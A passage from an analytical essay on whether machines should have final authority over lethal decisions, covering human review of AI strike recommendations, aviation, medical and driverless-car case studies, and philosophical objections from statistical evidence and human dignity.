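The crew's mistake was partly due to how their equipment displayed information. Altitude appeared as a changing number, so sailors under attack had to compare readings to tell whether the plane was climbing. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff later recommended looking into a display that would show this directly. A soldier reviewing a strike similarly needs to see the evidence itself, including how old it is and anything that counts against the attack. If he sees only a label and a confidence score, he can't tell if either is wrong.

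He also needs to form his own view before he sees the system's. In the commander's district, for example, the results improve greatly if she fires only at people whom both her soldiers and the system have marked, provided the soldiers' errors are independent of the system's.

| Who must mark the person | Fighters found, of 50 | Civilians marked, of 950 | Harm if $c$ is 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 40 | 38 | 352 |
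| System | 45 | 19 | 176 |
| Both, independently | 36 | about 1 | about 21 |

The soldiers' errors and the system's would rarely be fully independent, since both watch the same footage. With a correlation of 0.3 between their errors on civilians, they would mark about nine of the same civilians instead of one. If the soldiers saw the system's answers first and agreed with them, they would veto none of its 19 errors on civilians.

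Research on diagnosis supports having people and AI make their judgments separately. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of doctors and AI models did better than either alone, because the doctors and the models made different errors. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) finds that combining independent judgments from people and AI is more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) explains that advice can do harm when people don't realize how much of the AI's information they already have, and so count the same evidence twice. For example, a soldier who thinks a blurred object is a rifle may feel sure once the system agrees, even though the system relied on the same blurred view.

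Reviewers need time to judge independently, so the number of strikes has to depend on how many they can check properly. A soldier reviewing a strike also needs the authority to stop it without first persuading a superior, and without facing more blame for a mistaken veto than for a mistaken approval.

An army can test whether human review works by adding known mistakes to the reviewers' queue, much as airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to scans of real bags. It could insert recorded cases of civilians, set up so that approving one would not fire a weapon, and count how many the reviewers stop. These tests would give reviewers feedback they rarely get in war, keep them alert when the system's own mistakes are rare, and identify those with the skill of the best bail judges.

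### A veto in one direction

A person who can overrule the system might also order a strike that it has rejected. Such an order gains one fighter if it is right and costs a wrongful killing if it is not, so it reduces harm only when

$$q > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

The standard for an order is therefore much stricter than the standard for a veto, unless the two mistakes are equally bad.

| How much worse a wrongful killing is than a missed fighter | Vetoes must be right more than | Orders must be right more than |
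|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% of the time | 50% of the time |
| 3 times | 25% | 75% |
| 9 times | 10% | 90% |
| 99 times | 1% | 99% |

Few of the experts in these studies could meet a 90 percent standard when overruling a rule that outperforms them, but many might meet a 10 percent standard. This is a good reason to let soldiers stop the system's strikes but not order strikes it has rejected. This restriction would have helped on the Vincennes if the ship's software had been able to reject the target.

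The argument reverses when holding fire is the worse mistake. If a missile is heading for a city, failing to intercept it may be far worse than firing at a false target over an empty sea, so an operator's vetoes would have to be right nearly every time to improve the result. The operator might do more good with the power to order an interception than with a veto. The Patriot's operators needed different powers against missiles and aircraft, because firing at an airplane mistaken for a missile can kill the people aboard.

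A veto also lets the system act whenever the soldier does not answer, so every lapse of attention counts as consent. Requiring his approval prevents this, but it does not help if he approves everything.

Premise 5 is therefore doubtful for attacks on people in the commander's district. In her trial, the system outperformed her soldiers, but requiring both to mark a target independently could spare most of the civilians that the system would kill alone. She should require this where she has minutes to decide, and test her reviewers with false targets before relying on them. When there are only seconds to decide, as in some kinds of air defense, a soldier has no time to form an independent view, so requiring his approval would either be a formality or prevent the system from firing.

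## Where machines already have the last word

In several fields, people have already given a machine or a formula final authority over life-and-death decisions, often because a person would have too little time to decide well. These cases can help the commander see what besides the error rate determined whether the arrangement worked.

### Obeying the collision-avoidance system

Airliners carry a system called TCAS, which exchanges radio signals with nearby aircraft. If two planes are about to collide, their computers coordinate so that one crew hears an instruction to climb and the other hears one to descend. At high altitude, the instructions come about 35 seconds before the planes would meet. The pilots have to carry out the instructions themselves.

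On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet with 69 people on board and a DHL cargo plane with two pilots were flying at 36,000 feet toward the same point above Überlingen, Germany. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes how the Swiss controller was working alone and moving between two radar screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled his phones and his visual collision alert. He noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS, the automated collision-avoidance system on both planes, instructed the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian copilot objected that the system's instruction was to climb, but the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The DHL crew obeyed TCAS, so both planes descended until they collided, killing all 71 people.

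The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed the same authority, either TCAS or the controller. If both had obeyed TCAS, the planes would have moved apart. If both had ignored it, the DHL plane would have stayed level and passed about 1,100 feet above the Russian one, which had descended to 34,890 feet. They collided because the DHL crew obeyed TCAS while the Russian crew obeyed the controller. Two people who have to coordinate need to follow the same rule, even if each has good reasons for an exception.

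It also made sense to give TCAS authority over the controller, because it issues an instruction only when the normal methods of keeping planes apart have failed. A controller may be right nearly all the time, but pilots need to know how often he is right when the alarm is sounding, and by then he has usually missed something. The controller at Überlingen also told the Russian crew that the other plane was on their right when it was approaching from their left.

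The two airlines had trained their crews differently, and the rules they relied on were partly contradictory. In January 2001 the same conflict had nearly caused a collision in Japan between two airliners, one of them carrying more than 400 people. Japanese investigators sent their recommendations to the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, a few weeks after Überlingen. Since November 2003 the agency has stressed in its procedures that pilots must follow TCAS and never maneuver against it. Engineers later changed the software so it could reverse its instructions in more situations.

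### The F-16 and the 737 MAX

Some aircraft systems go further and take the controls. According to Air Force Magazine, flying into the ground caused 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, often because the pilot was disoriented or unconscious. The US Air Force tried six warning systems, but the accident rate did not change. An unconscious pilot cannot respond to a warning, and other pilots found the early alarms so annoying that they ignored them or switched them off.

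In 2014 the Air Force began installing software that takes control of a plane to keep it from hitting the ground. The software compares the plane's path with a digital map of the terrain. When the pilot would have less than a second left to react, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and gives back control. Test pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact, so the software rarely interferes with anything a pilot would do on purpose, and pilots can disable it.

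Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the software with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organizations helped develop the system and have an interest in its success, but such claims are fairly easy to check. Cockpit video of one rescue shows a student's plane diving while he was unconscious, then leveling out.

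The Boeing 737 MAX also had software, known as MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without the pilots' consent. Two sensors on the nose measured the angle between the plane and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and it could do so repeatedly. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading caused MCAS to push a Lion Air plane into the sea off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines plane crashed after a similar failure, killing 157.

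Pilots could stop MCAS if they recognized the problem. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same plane, cut the power to the motor that was moving the tail, and landed safely. Boeing and the FAA told pilots about this procedure after the first crash. The Ethiopian crew cut the power too, but they were flying too fast to adjust the tail by hand. When they restored the power, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

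Before the second 737 MAX crash, the FAA had estimated that the fleet, if left uncorrected, might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. After that crash, regulators grounded them for 20 months. The corrected software compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never pushes the nose down harder than a pilot can counter by pulling back. It now resembles the F-16 system, which intervenes briefly and then returns control to the pilot.

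### Who gets a liver

Since 2002 the United States has used a formula to rank patients waiting for a liver transplant. Before that, a patient's place on the list depended heavily on how long he had waited and on doctors' impressions of symptoms such as confusion. The MELD score, short for Model for End-Stage Liver Disease, predicts a patient's risk of dying within three months. The original version used three blood tests:

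$$\text{MELD} = 3.78\ln B + 11.2\ln I + 9.57\ln C + 6.43$$

$B$ is bilirubin, which rises as the liver fails, $I$ measures how slowly the blood clots, and $C$ is creatinine, which builds up when the kidneys fail. A patient with values of 4, 2 and 2 scores 26. Deaths on the waiting list fell after the change, and patients survived their transplants about as often as before. A modest increase in donated livers may explain part of the improvement.

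The formula was also biased against women, who tend to have less muscle than men and so produce less creatinine. A woman whose kidneys were failing just as badly might have a creatinine level of 1.5 instead of 2, which would give her a score of 23 and put her behind the man with 26. A national registry records the patients, their scores and what happened to them, and researchers used it to discover that women were more likely to die waiting. A version adopted in 2023 gives women extra points. Doctors still have some discretion, since a surgeon can refuse an organ and a review board can raise the priority of patients whose danger the blood tests miss.

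Britain's score, in use since 2018, has caused more dispute. It estimates how much longer each patient would live with the liver than without it, but counts only the next five years. This limit can hurt younger patients.

| | Gain over 5 years | Gain over 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Patient aged 30 | 0.8 years (4.6 with a transplant, 3.8 without) | 14 years (20 with, 6 without) |
| Patient aged 60 | 2.2 years (4.2 with, 2.0 without) | 9.5 years (12 with, 2.5 without) |

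The older patient gets the liver under the five-year rule, and the younger one would get it under the 25-year rule, even though the predictions are the same. The shorter period is more practical because survival is easier to predict over five years than over 25. But someone chose that period, and as Recht's argument about penalties implies, the choice determined which ranking was "best."

### Prescriptions in Utah

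Utah is testing whether AI can prescribe medicine without a doctor's approval. Since January 2026, patients have been able to renew about 190 medicines, including drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure, through Doctronic, an AI service. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) explains that a doctor must check the first 250 renewals in each group of medicines before they go to the pharmacy. Doctors check the next 1,000 only after the AI has issued them. After that, the AI renews prescriptions alone, and doctors review a random sample of about 10 percent, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

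The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the program only after it had started. In April it asked the state to suspend the program immediately, arguing that each renewal is a chance to check the dose, the side effects and whether the drug still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that the AI must refer cases with conflicting information to a physician, and that patients and pharmacists can always request one. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents but no robust evidence of benefits. At that point, doctors were still approving every request. From January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, so there is little evidence yet about how it performs alone.

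In October, Nolla Health began a pilot in Utah in which AI issues new prescriptions, but only for acne treatments applied to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives a starting price of $4.99 a month. The AI can choose only from treatments approved in advance. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI prescribes alone in the next stage of 500 patients while a physician reviews its decisions daily, and after that physicians review a weekly sample. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), the company may not disclaim liability for physical harm. Utah waived its own restrictions for the pilot, but federal law is less settled. Associated Press'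 *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene.

A third pilot, for psychiatric medicines, sets a standard for loosening review. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to agree with physicians in more than 98 percent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. But agreement with a physician does not show that a patient did well, and the agreement rate counts harmless and dangerous disagreements the same. Even if none of the 1,250 patients came to serious harm, the risk could still be about one in 400 under the rule of three.

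An army could copy the stages, but they would protect people less, because an officer who finds a bad strike in a daily review can't undo it, while a doctor who finds a bad prescription can often call the patient and change it.

### Driverless cars

The best evidence that a machine can outperform people in a dangerous public setting comes from driverless taxis. By June 2026, Alphabet's taxi company, Waymo, had driven 271 million miles in five American metropolitan areas without a person at the wheel. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

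| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that federal regulators require. It also publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. The human rates come from police records and exclude freeways. Waymo adjusts them to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because people don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent.

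The human average in this comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. The cars can also request information from a remote worker in confusing situations. These factors are unlikely to fully account for reductions this large, but none of the areas gets much snow, so the results may not hold in a Minnesota winter.

Waymo acknowledges that its cars haven't yet driven enough miles to judge deaths separately. Americans die on the road at a rate of a little over one per 100 million miles, so about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. Even if there had been none, the true rate could be as high as 1.1 per 100 million, close to the human one. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, since Waymo's cars were in about three serious crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers. Cars that avoid serious injuries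 this well probably avoid deaths too, unless their rare failures are unusually lethal.

More driving could cancel part of the gain, just as more strikes can cancel the benefit of a lower error rate. Waymo suggests that driverless cars would have to increase total mileage by more than 80 percent to cause a net increase in crashes. Its own injury rates imply a larger margin, because the cars would have to drive more than five times the miles they replaced before total injuries rose.

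### Guns that fire at missiles

Militaries gave machines final authority over incoming missiles decades before the drone attacks in Ukraine. The Phalanx, a gun mounted on warships, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile automatically. In January 2024 the American destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi missile about a mile away over the Red Sea. A missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers that distance in six seconds.

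The gun's computer has a much easier task than identifying a fighter. It looks for a fast object heading for the ship, and usually nobody is inside that object. A mistaken shot at an empty patch of sea wastes ammunition, while a missile that gets through could kill much of the crew. The captain can also switch off the automatic mode when friendly aircraft are close.

These guns still sometimes fire at the wrong target. In 1991 the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses a missile's radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate was in automatic mode, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri, though nobody died. The Patriot shootdowns were deadlier because the system mistook crewed aircraft for missiles. Automatic defense is therefore easiest to justify where commanders can keep the sky clear of crewed aircraft.

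### What attacks on people have in common with these cases

Six features help explain why people could give these machines authority, or discover that they had given it too soon.

| Case | Quick, undisputed feedback | Narrow task | Nobody trying to deceive it | Limited harm per error | People at risk benefit or agreed | Independent investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
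| F-16 ground avoidance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| 737 MAX software | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Liver scores | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Mostly | Yes |
| Utah prescribing | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Partly |
| Driverless cars | Yes | No | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Missile defense | Mostly | Yes | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly |
| Attacks on people | Rarely | Partly | No | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |

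Some of these entries are judgment calls. Patients and doctors have little reason to manipulate a liver score until a life depends on it, but in 2012 German authorities found that doctors at several hospitals had falsified data to move their patients up the transplant waiting list. Pedestrians never agreed to share the road with driverless cars, but they benefit because Waymo's cars had 93 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had.

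The 737 MAX software has almost the same features as TCAS, yet it contributed to crashes that killed 346 people, so these features do not guarantee that a machine is safe. They did make it possible to find and correct the fault afterward. Preventing the crashes would have required better engineering, including a second sensor, and pilots who knew what the software did. A machine also does not need all six features. Driving, for example, is a broad task, but hundreds of millions of recorded miles have made up for that.

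Attacks on people lack the features that made correction possible. The army often never learns whom it killed, and when it does, it usually investigates itself. Its enemy is also trying to fool the machine. One error may do little harm if a drone carries a small explosive, but a larger weapon can destroy a school. Civilians might benefit if the machine replaced less accurate soldiers in the same attacks, but they would not benefit from additional attacks. The person the machine targets does not benefit in either case.

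### Is it a double standard?

Many people who welcome driverless cars reject autonomous weapons. Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argues that this is a double standard, because almost every argument against the weapons also applies to the cars. Hackers could take over either. A car has to interpret a police officer's hand signals and the behavior of drivers who break the rules, which he thinks is no easier than telling a fighter from a civilian. It can also be unclear who is responsible when either machine kills someone. Philosophers usually try to solve these problems for cars but treat them as reasons to ban autonomous weapons.

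He is right that objecting to every machine that might malfunction or kill would rule out far too much. But he also says that whether driverless cars or autonomous weapons would reduce deaths and injuries is an empirical question. Since he wrote, much public evidence has accumulated about driverless cars, but nothing comparable about autonomous weapons. Someone who demands the same evidence for both can therefore accept the cars and reject the weapons.

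The two technologies also differ in whether anyone tries to deceive them. A fighter hiding in a crowd benefits from being mistaken for a civilian. Dombrovszki accepts that camouflage and mimicry are common in war, but he thinks everyone has an interest in a clear distinction between fighters and civilians. An army may also use autonomous weapons outside militarized zones, as shown by the drone that killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Dombrovszki expected these weapons to operate only inside such zones, where a malfunction would probably harm only combatants.

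Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defended the distinction in 2015, arguing that cars have a peaceful purpose and rarely have to choose whom to kill, whereas weapons make that choice constantly. Dombrovszki replies that fighters are lawful targets, so only accidental killings of civilians should count, which makes the difference much smaller. But a machine that makes lethal choices more often also has more chances to make mistakes. Waymo's cars have had about one serious crash for every 90 million miles, while even an accurate weapon might choose the wrong person once in every 100 strikes.

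Purves and his coauthors were also willing to accept that their standard might rule out driverless cars. Ruling them out would be consistent, but it would lead to many more injuries. By Waymo's count, its cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance.

Anyone who demands perfection from weapons but only improvement from cars does apply a double standard, as does anyone who rejects a weapon merely because it fires automatically. A gun that shoots down incoming shells is more like TCAS than a drone hunting for soldiers. The commander could reasonably let such a gun defend her base without a soldier approving each shot, provided she keeps crewed aircraft out of its range and its debris would not fall on people's homes. That decision would not commit her to letting the system in her drones choose whom to kill.

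## Moral objections that remain if the machine is more accurate

Suppose better evidence removes the commander's doubts about accuracy by showing that, in her district, the system would kill fewer civilians than her soldiers would and its rare failures would be no worse than theirs. According to Premise 6 of the fewer-errors argument, letting the machine decide would then sacrifice nothing of comparable moral weight.

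Some opponents of autonomous weapons think they should attack the premise that machines are more accurate. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer (2019) warn against relying on the objection that machines confuse civilians with fighters, because engineers might fix that problem and because the objection suggests that machines may attack fighters freely as long as no civilian gets hurt. The remaining objections concern the kind of evidence on which a machine kills and whether a machine should make the decision at all.

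### Evidence about a group

In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport objected to predictions like the ones Burgess had made for parolees, on the grounds that "psychological causation is always personal and never actuarial." If 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, he wrote, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of doing so. In Allport's view, that delinquent either will or won't, and someone who knew every cause at work in his life could say which. Meehl quoted the objection in his 1954 book, and Recht reprints it.

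This is unhelpful as advice about prediction, because nobody knows every cause. In 1952 the epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill answered a similar complaint from doctors. He argued that if each patient were too unique for statistics, doctors could not learn from their earlier patients either, and they plainly do. Soldiers likewise recognize a fighter because he resembles fighters they have seen before.

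Allport's complaint has more force when somebody uses the prediction as a reason to harm the person it describes. A man choosing between two guns in Russian roulette uses a probability for his own benefit. The commander would use one against the man on the roof, who could fairly ask what he had done to make himself a target. His objection has three premises:

1. Deliberately killing a person requires evidence about him, and not only about a group to which he belongs.
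2. A probability drawn from past cases is evidence only about a group.
3. The machine's verdict is a probability drawn from past cases.

If all three are true, the commander may not kill anyone on the machine's verdict alone, however rarely it is wrong.

### The gatecrashers

Philosophers of law have studied this kind of evidence with an example from L. Jonathan Cohen's *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid, and nobody kept a record of who did. The organizers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The chance that he did not pay is 50.1 percent, and civil courts usually ask only whether a claim is more likely true than false. Yet it seems wrong for the court to find against him.

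Better odds do not make a verdict against the spectator much easier to accept. If only ten of the 1,000 spectators had paid, the chance that a random spectator is a gatecrasher would be 99 percent, which is probably higher than the reliability of many eyewitnesses whom courts believe. Most people still think that a spectator sued on this evidence should win. If he lost, the organizers could use the same evidence to win against all 1,000, including the ten who had paid.

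Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the count lacks a causal connection to what this man did. If a guard correctly testifies that he saw the man climb the fence, the climbing caused the testimony. Nothing the man did explains in the same way why the count is evidence against him. But if he did climb in, he is one of the 990, so his climbing helped produce the count. Thomson therefore needs a precise account of which kind of causal connection matters.

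David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Evidence is *sensitive* if it would probably have been different had the fact been different. If the man had paid, the guard probably would not have reported seeing him on the fence. But the count would only have changed from 990 to 989, which would have been almost equally strong evidence against him.

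Enoch and his coauthors also argue that a legal system should care about this because courts that act on insensitive evidence give people no reason to obey the law. A spectator who knows that the court will rely on the count gains nothing by buying a ticket, because he will lose the case whether he pays or not.

### Strikes based on patterns of behavior

The United States has used drones in Pakistan and Yemen for *signature strikes*, attacks on people whose names the operators did not know but whose behavior resembled that of militants. Systems like Lavender can search a whole population for such patterns.

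Some patterns pass both tests. If a man is carrying mortar rounds to a launcher, his own actions produce the image on the screen, and the image would look different if he were a farmer walking to a field. Being a man of fighting age in a certain valley fails the tests because it is true of farmers as well as fighters, just as paying spectators and gatecrashers both have seats at the rodeo.

A low error rate does not show which kind of evidence a machine is using. In the invented town of 100,000, the system wrongly flagged only 1 percent of civilians, so it would probably leave the average civilian alone. But it might still have flagged a particular man it identified as militia, even if he had been a civilian. Suppose the system relies heavily on phone contacts and the man's brother is in the militia. His brother would still have called him if he had refused to join, so the system might well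 have flagged him anyway.

The useful comparison is with other men who have a brother in the militia. Suppose there are 1,000 of them in the town, and 700 are fighters themselves. The system flags 630 of the 700 fighters and 180 of the 300 civilians. The chance that this man is a fighter was 70 percent before the system flagged him, and it is now 78 percent (630 out of 810). The system has added little to what anyone could have guessed from his family.

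The argument about incentives is then stronger than in the rodeo case. A young man who expects the army to kill the brothers of fighters has less reason to stay out of the militia, since staying out does little to protect him.

An army needs evidence that is sensitive to a man's own conduct and also makes it very likely that he is a fighter. Sensitivity alone is not enough. After most of the fighters left the town, most of the people the system flagged were civilians, and this would have been true even if each flag had depended entirely on what the person was doing.

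These examples show that premise 2 of the man's objection is false. A model trained on thousands of pictures of other people's rifles can provide evidence about the rifle in this man's hands, just as a soldier's training helps him interpret what he sees. The objection does rule out killing people for belonging to a group, whether a machine or a soldier does it.

A man's family, address and age can help predict whether he is a fighter, so a machine that uses them may make fewer errors than one that does not. An army that refused to kill people because of such facts would sometimes have to accept the less accurate machine, which matters for premise 6 of the fewer-errors argument.

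### Killing under uncertainty

Soldiers cannot always wait for evidence that would satisfy a court, because somebody may die if they wrongly spare a fighter. When a court wrongly lets a gatecrasher off, the organizers lose only the price of a ticket.

In *In Dubious Battle* (2018), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that decisions to kill under uncertainty should weigh how likely each outcome is against how serious it would be. He rejects a fixed threshold, like the criminal courts' standard of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Suppose a man in a crowded market seems to be reaching for the trigger of a bomb. A 60 percent chance that he is a bomber might justify shooting him if nothing else could stop him. A 95 percent chance that a sleeping man is a fighter might not justify bombing his house if soldiers could arrest him in the morning. A fixed threshold of 90 percent would forbid the shooting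 and permit the bombing.

Lazar also argues, in *Sparing Civilians* (2015), that killing an innocent person is worse the more likely it was beforehand that the person was innocent. If he is right, an army that killed civilians because strong evidence indicated they were fighters did less wrong than one that killed the same number by taking large risks with their lives.

On this approach, evidence about a group can contribute to a decision to fire, especially in an emergency. It is a poor basis for a list of thousands of people whom an army plans to kill in their homes, because the army usually has time to look for better evidence.

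### Who should obey the machine

Good evidence does not settle who should act on it. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) and later papers, the philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of when people should let somebody else decide for them. On his account, a directive normally binds a person if she would act better on the reasons she already has by following it than by deciding for herself. She should then let it replace her own judgment on that question, because weighing it against her own opinion each time would bring back the errors she was trying to avoid.

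According to the fewer-errors argument, the commander should let the system decide because she already has reasons to stop fighters and spare civilians, and she would do both better by following it than by relying on her soldiers. This argument fits Raz's account, as does Dawes's advice that professionals withdraw from the prediction.

Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well. People should choose their own friends and spouses, for example, even if a matchmaker would choose better. A critic of autonomous weapons might say that killing is another exception. But somebody who insists on choosing her own husband mainly risks her own happiness, while a commander who insists on deciding for herself whom to kill would be risking other people's lives. The commander's interest in making up her own mind could not justify that risk.

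Two other features of Raz's account are more useful to the critic. First, a machine has authority only over the questions it judges better, so one that is better at identifying fighters gains no authority over how many civilian deaths a strike is worth. Second, a person may reject a clearly mistaken directive if she can see the mistake without redoing all the work. Raz's example is a sum of thirty numbers, only one of which has a fraction. Anyone can see that a whole-number answer is wrong without adding them up. Similarly, a soldier who sees that the system has marked a toddler as a target can recognize the mistake without repeating the system's analysis.

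The biggest limitation of Raz's test is that it concerns only the person who obeys. It can show that the commander would act better on her own reasons by following the machine. But the man on the roof is not following the machine, so the test does not cover any complaint he might have about how she kills him. Similarly, a jailer might do best by carrying out the orders of a very accurate judge, but a prisoner whom the judge had refused to hear could still object.

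Critics who think that killing by machine is wrong in itself therefore need a separate argument. Most versions have four premises:

1. When someone is to die, it matters morally whether the decision comes from someone who understands what killing a person means.
2. A machine does not understand this.
3. A machine with final authority makes the decision without anyone who does.
4. The loss is serious enough to outweigh the lives that the machine would save.

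Premise 2 holds for software that only recognizes people and weapons. Premise 1 is harder to defend than it looks. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write that many people find the idea of machines killing people grotesque, but that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a human kills a combatant. Riesen's argument on the Blog of the APA challenges Premise 4, since he requires any case for a ban to outweigh the moral reasons for the weapons.

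### Acting for the right reasons

One objection, made by Purves, Jenkins and Strawser in 2015, is that whoever kills should do it for the reasons that justify the killing. They imagined a racist who joins the army to kill people of the enemy's race but follows every rule and attacks only lawful targets, and a sociopath who kills the right people without being moved by any moral reason. They argued that a state has good reason not to send either man to war, and that a machine resembles the sociopath because it cannot act for moral reasons at all. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* explains that they apply the argument even to machines whose moral decisions are as good as a human's.

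Part of the unease about these soldiers may come from doubting that the racist would always follow the rules, as the example assumes. In a real army, nobody would trust him to do so when no one was watching, and it is hard to set that worry aside completely. Even if he always followed the rules, the contempt behind his killings would be disturbing, but a machine feels no contempt.

Real soldiers also have mixed motives. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that deploying a weapon that cannot act for a wrong reason is better than deploying troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right one. Preferring soldiers for their reasons alone would make sense only if the soldiers were ideal, and even then the weapon might be better because it saved more lives.

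Purves, Jenkins and Strawser consider their objection a strong reason against using autonomous weapons, but accept that other considerations can outweigh it, for instance if the machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. If a machine were only slightly better than the commander's soldiers, the objection might still be enough to rule it out.

### Dignity

Other critics say death by machine violates human dignity. The human rights lawyer Christof Heyns, who had investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity," according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) extends this objection to autonomous weapons in war. He accepts that machines may one day target better than people and save many lives,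 but still thinks states should not give them full autonomy.

Heyns argues that whoever programs or launches an autonomous weapon decides in advance that certain kinds of people will die, without knowing the situation each of them will be in. He compares this to a mandatory death penalty, which requires judges to sentence to death everyone who meets certain criteria, even a defendant who should plainly live. He also reports the philosopher Peter Asaro's argument that humanitarian law implicitly requires a deliberate human decision before anyone uses lethal force. On this view, people have no authority to kill without deliberating, so they can't pass that authority on to a machine.

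Heyns finds support in a 2006 ruling by Germany's Constitutional Court, which struck down a law that let the defense minister order the air force to shoot down an airliner terrorists were using as a weapon. The court relied partly on the dignity of the people on board, even though shooting down the plane might save others on the ground. The ruling shows that a court can refuse to trade dignity for lives. But it only weakly supports a rule against machines, because the law the court rejected left the decision to a human minister. The passengers were also innocent, whereas the man on the roof may be a lawful target.

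Heyns also argues that the machine reduces the person it targets to the "0's and 1's" of digital code and to an object for destruction. That person cannot make even a futile appeal to his enemy's humanity.

Dignity is difficult to argue with because it can mean so many things. Birnbacher (2016), in *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?*, notes that this openness has made the word useful in treaties, where it lets governments with very different philosophies agree. According to Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, Birnbacher uses the same point to argue that critics of autonomous weapons add nothing by calling an action a violation of dignity rather than simply wrong, unless they can identify a serious wrong to a particular person. Birnbacher looks for such a wrong only among civilians, because he regards soldiers as "part of the game."

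Zając agrees that critics must identify the wrong but thinks that Birnbacher dismisses the case of soldiers too quickly. An army can wrong enemy soldiers whom it may lawfully kill, for example by using treachery or causing unnecessary suffering. Critics could claim that killing by machine is another such wrong. They would then have to explain what it has in common with the others, since a bullet causes no more suffering when software aims it than when a person does.

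Zając also answers the charge that a machine kills arbitrarily. If its decisions reliably match what experts in humanitarian law would recommend, it must be responding to the considerations that matter under that law. A critic can doubt that such a machine will ever exist, but that is a separate objection about accuracy.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* points out that people who want to ban autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity have not agreed on a property that all these weapons have, that nothing else has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. Impersonal killing is not unique to autonomous weapons. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) gives the example of a soldier who fires a mortar at enemy positions and kills whoever happens to be there. NATO pilots over Kosovo in 1999 bombed coordinates from 15,000 feet and never saw their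 targets. If such killing violates dignity, so does much of modern war, and the argument leads to pacifism.

Horowitz suspects that the dignity argument romanticizes war. Britain suffered almost 60,000 casualties on the first day of the Battle of the Somme in 1916, and it is hard to see what dignity the soldiers gained from having humans fire the guns. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* adds that imprecise weapons have often left soldiers to die slowly and in misery. A machine that killed its target at once might be better in that respect.

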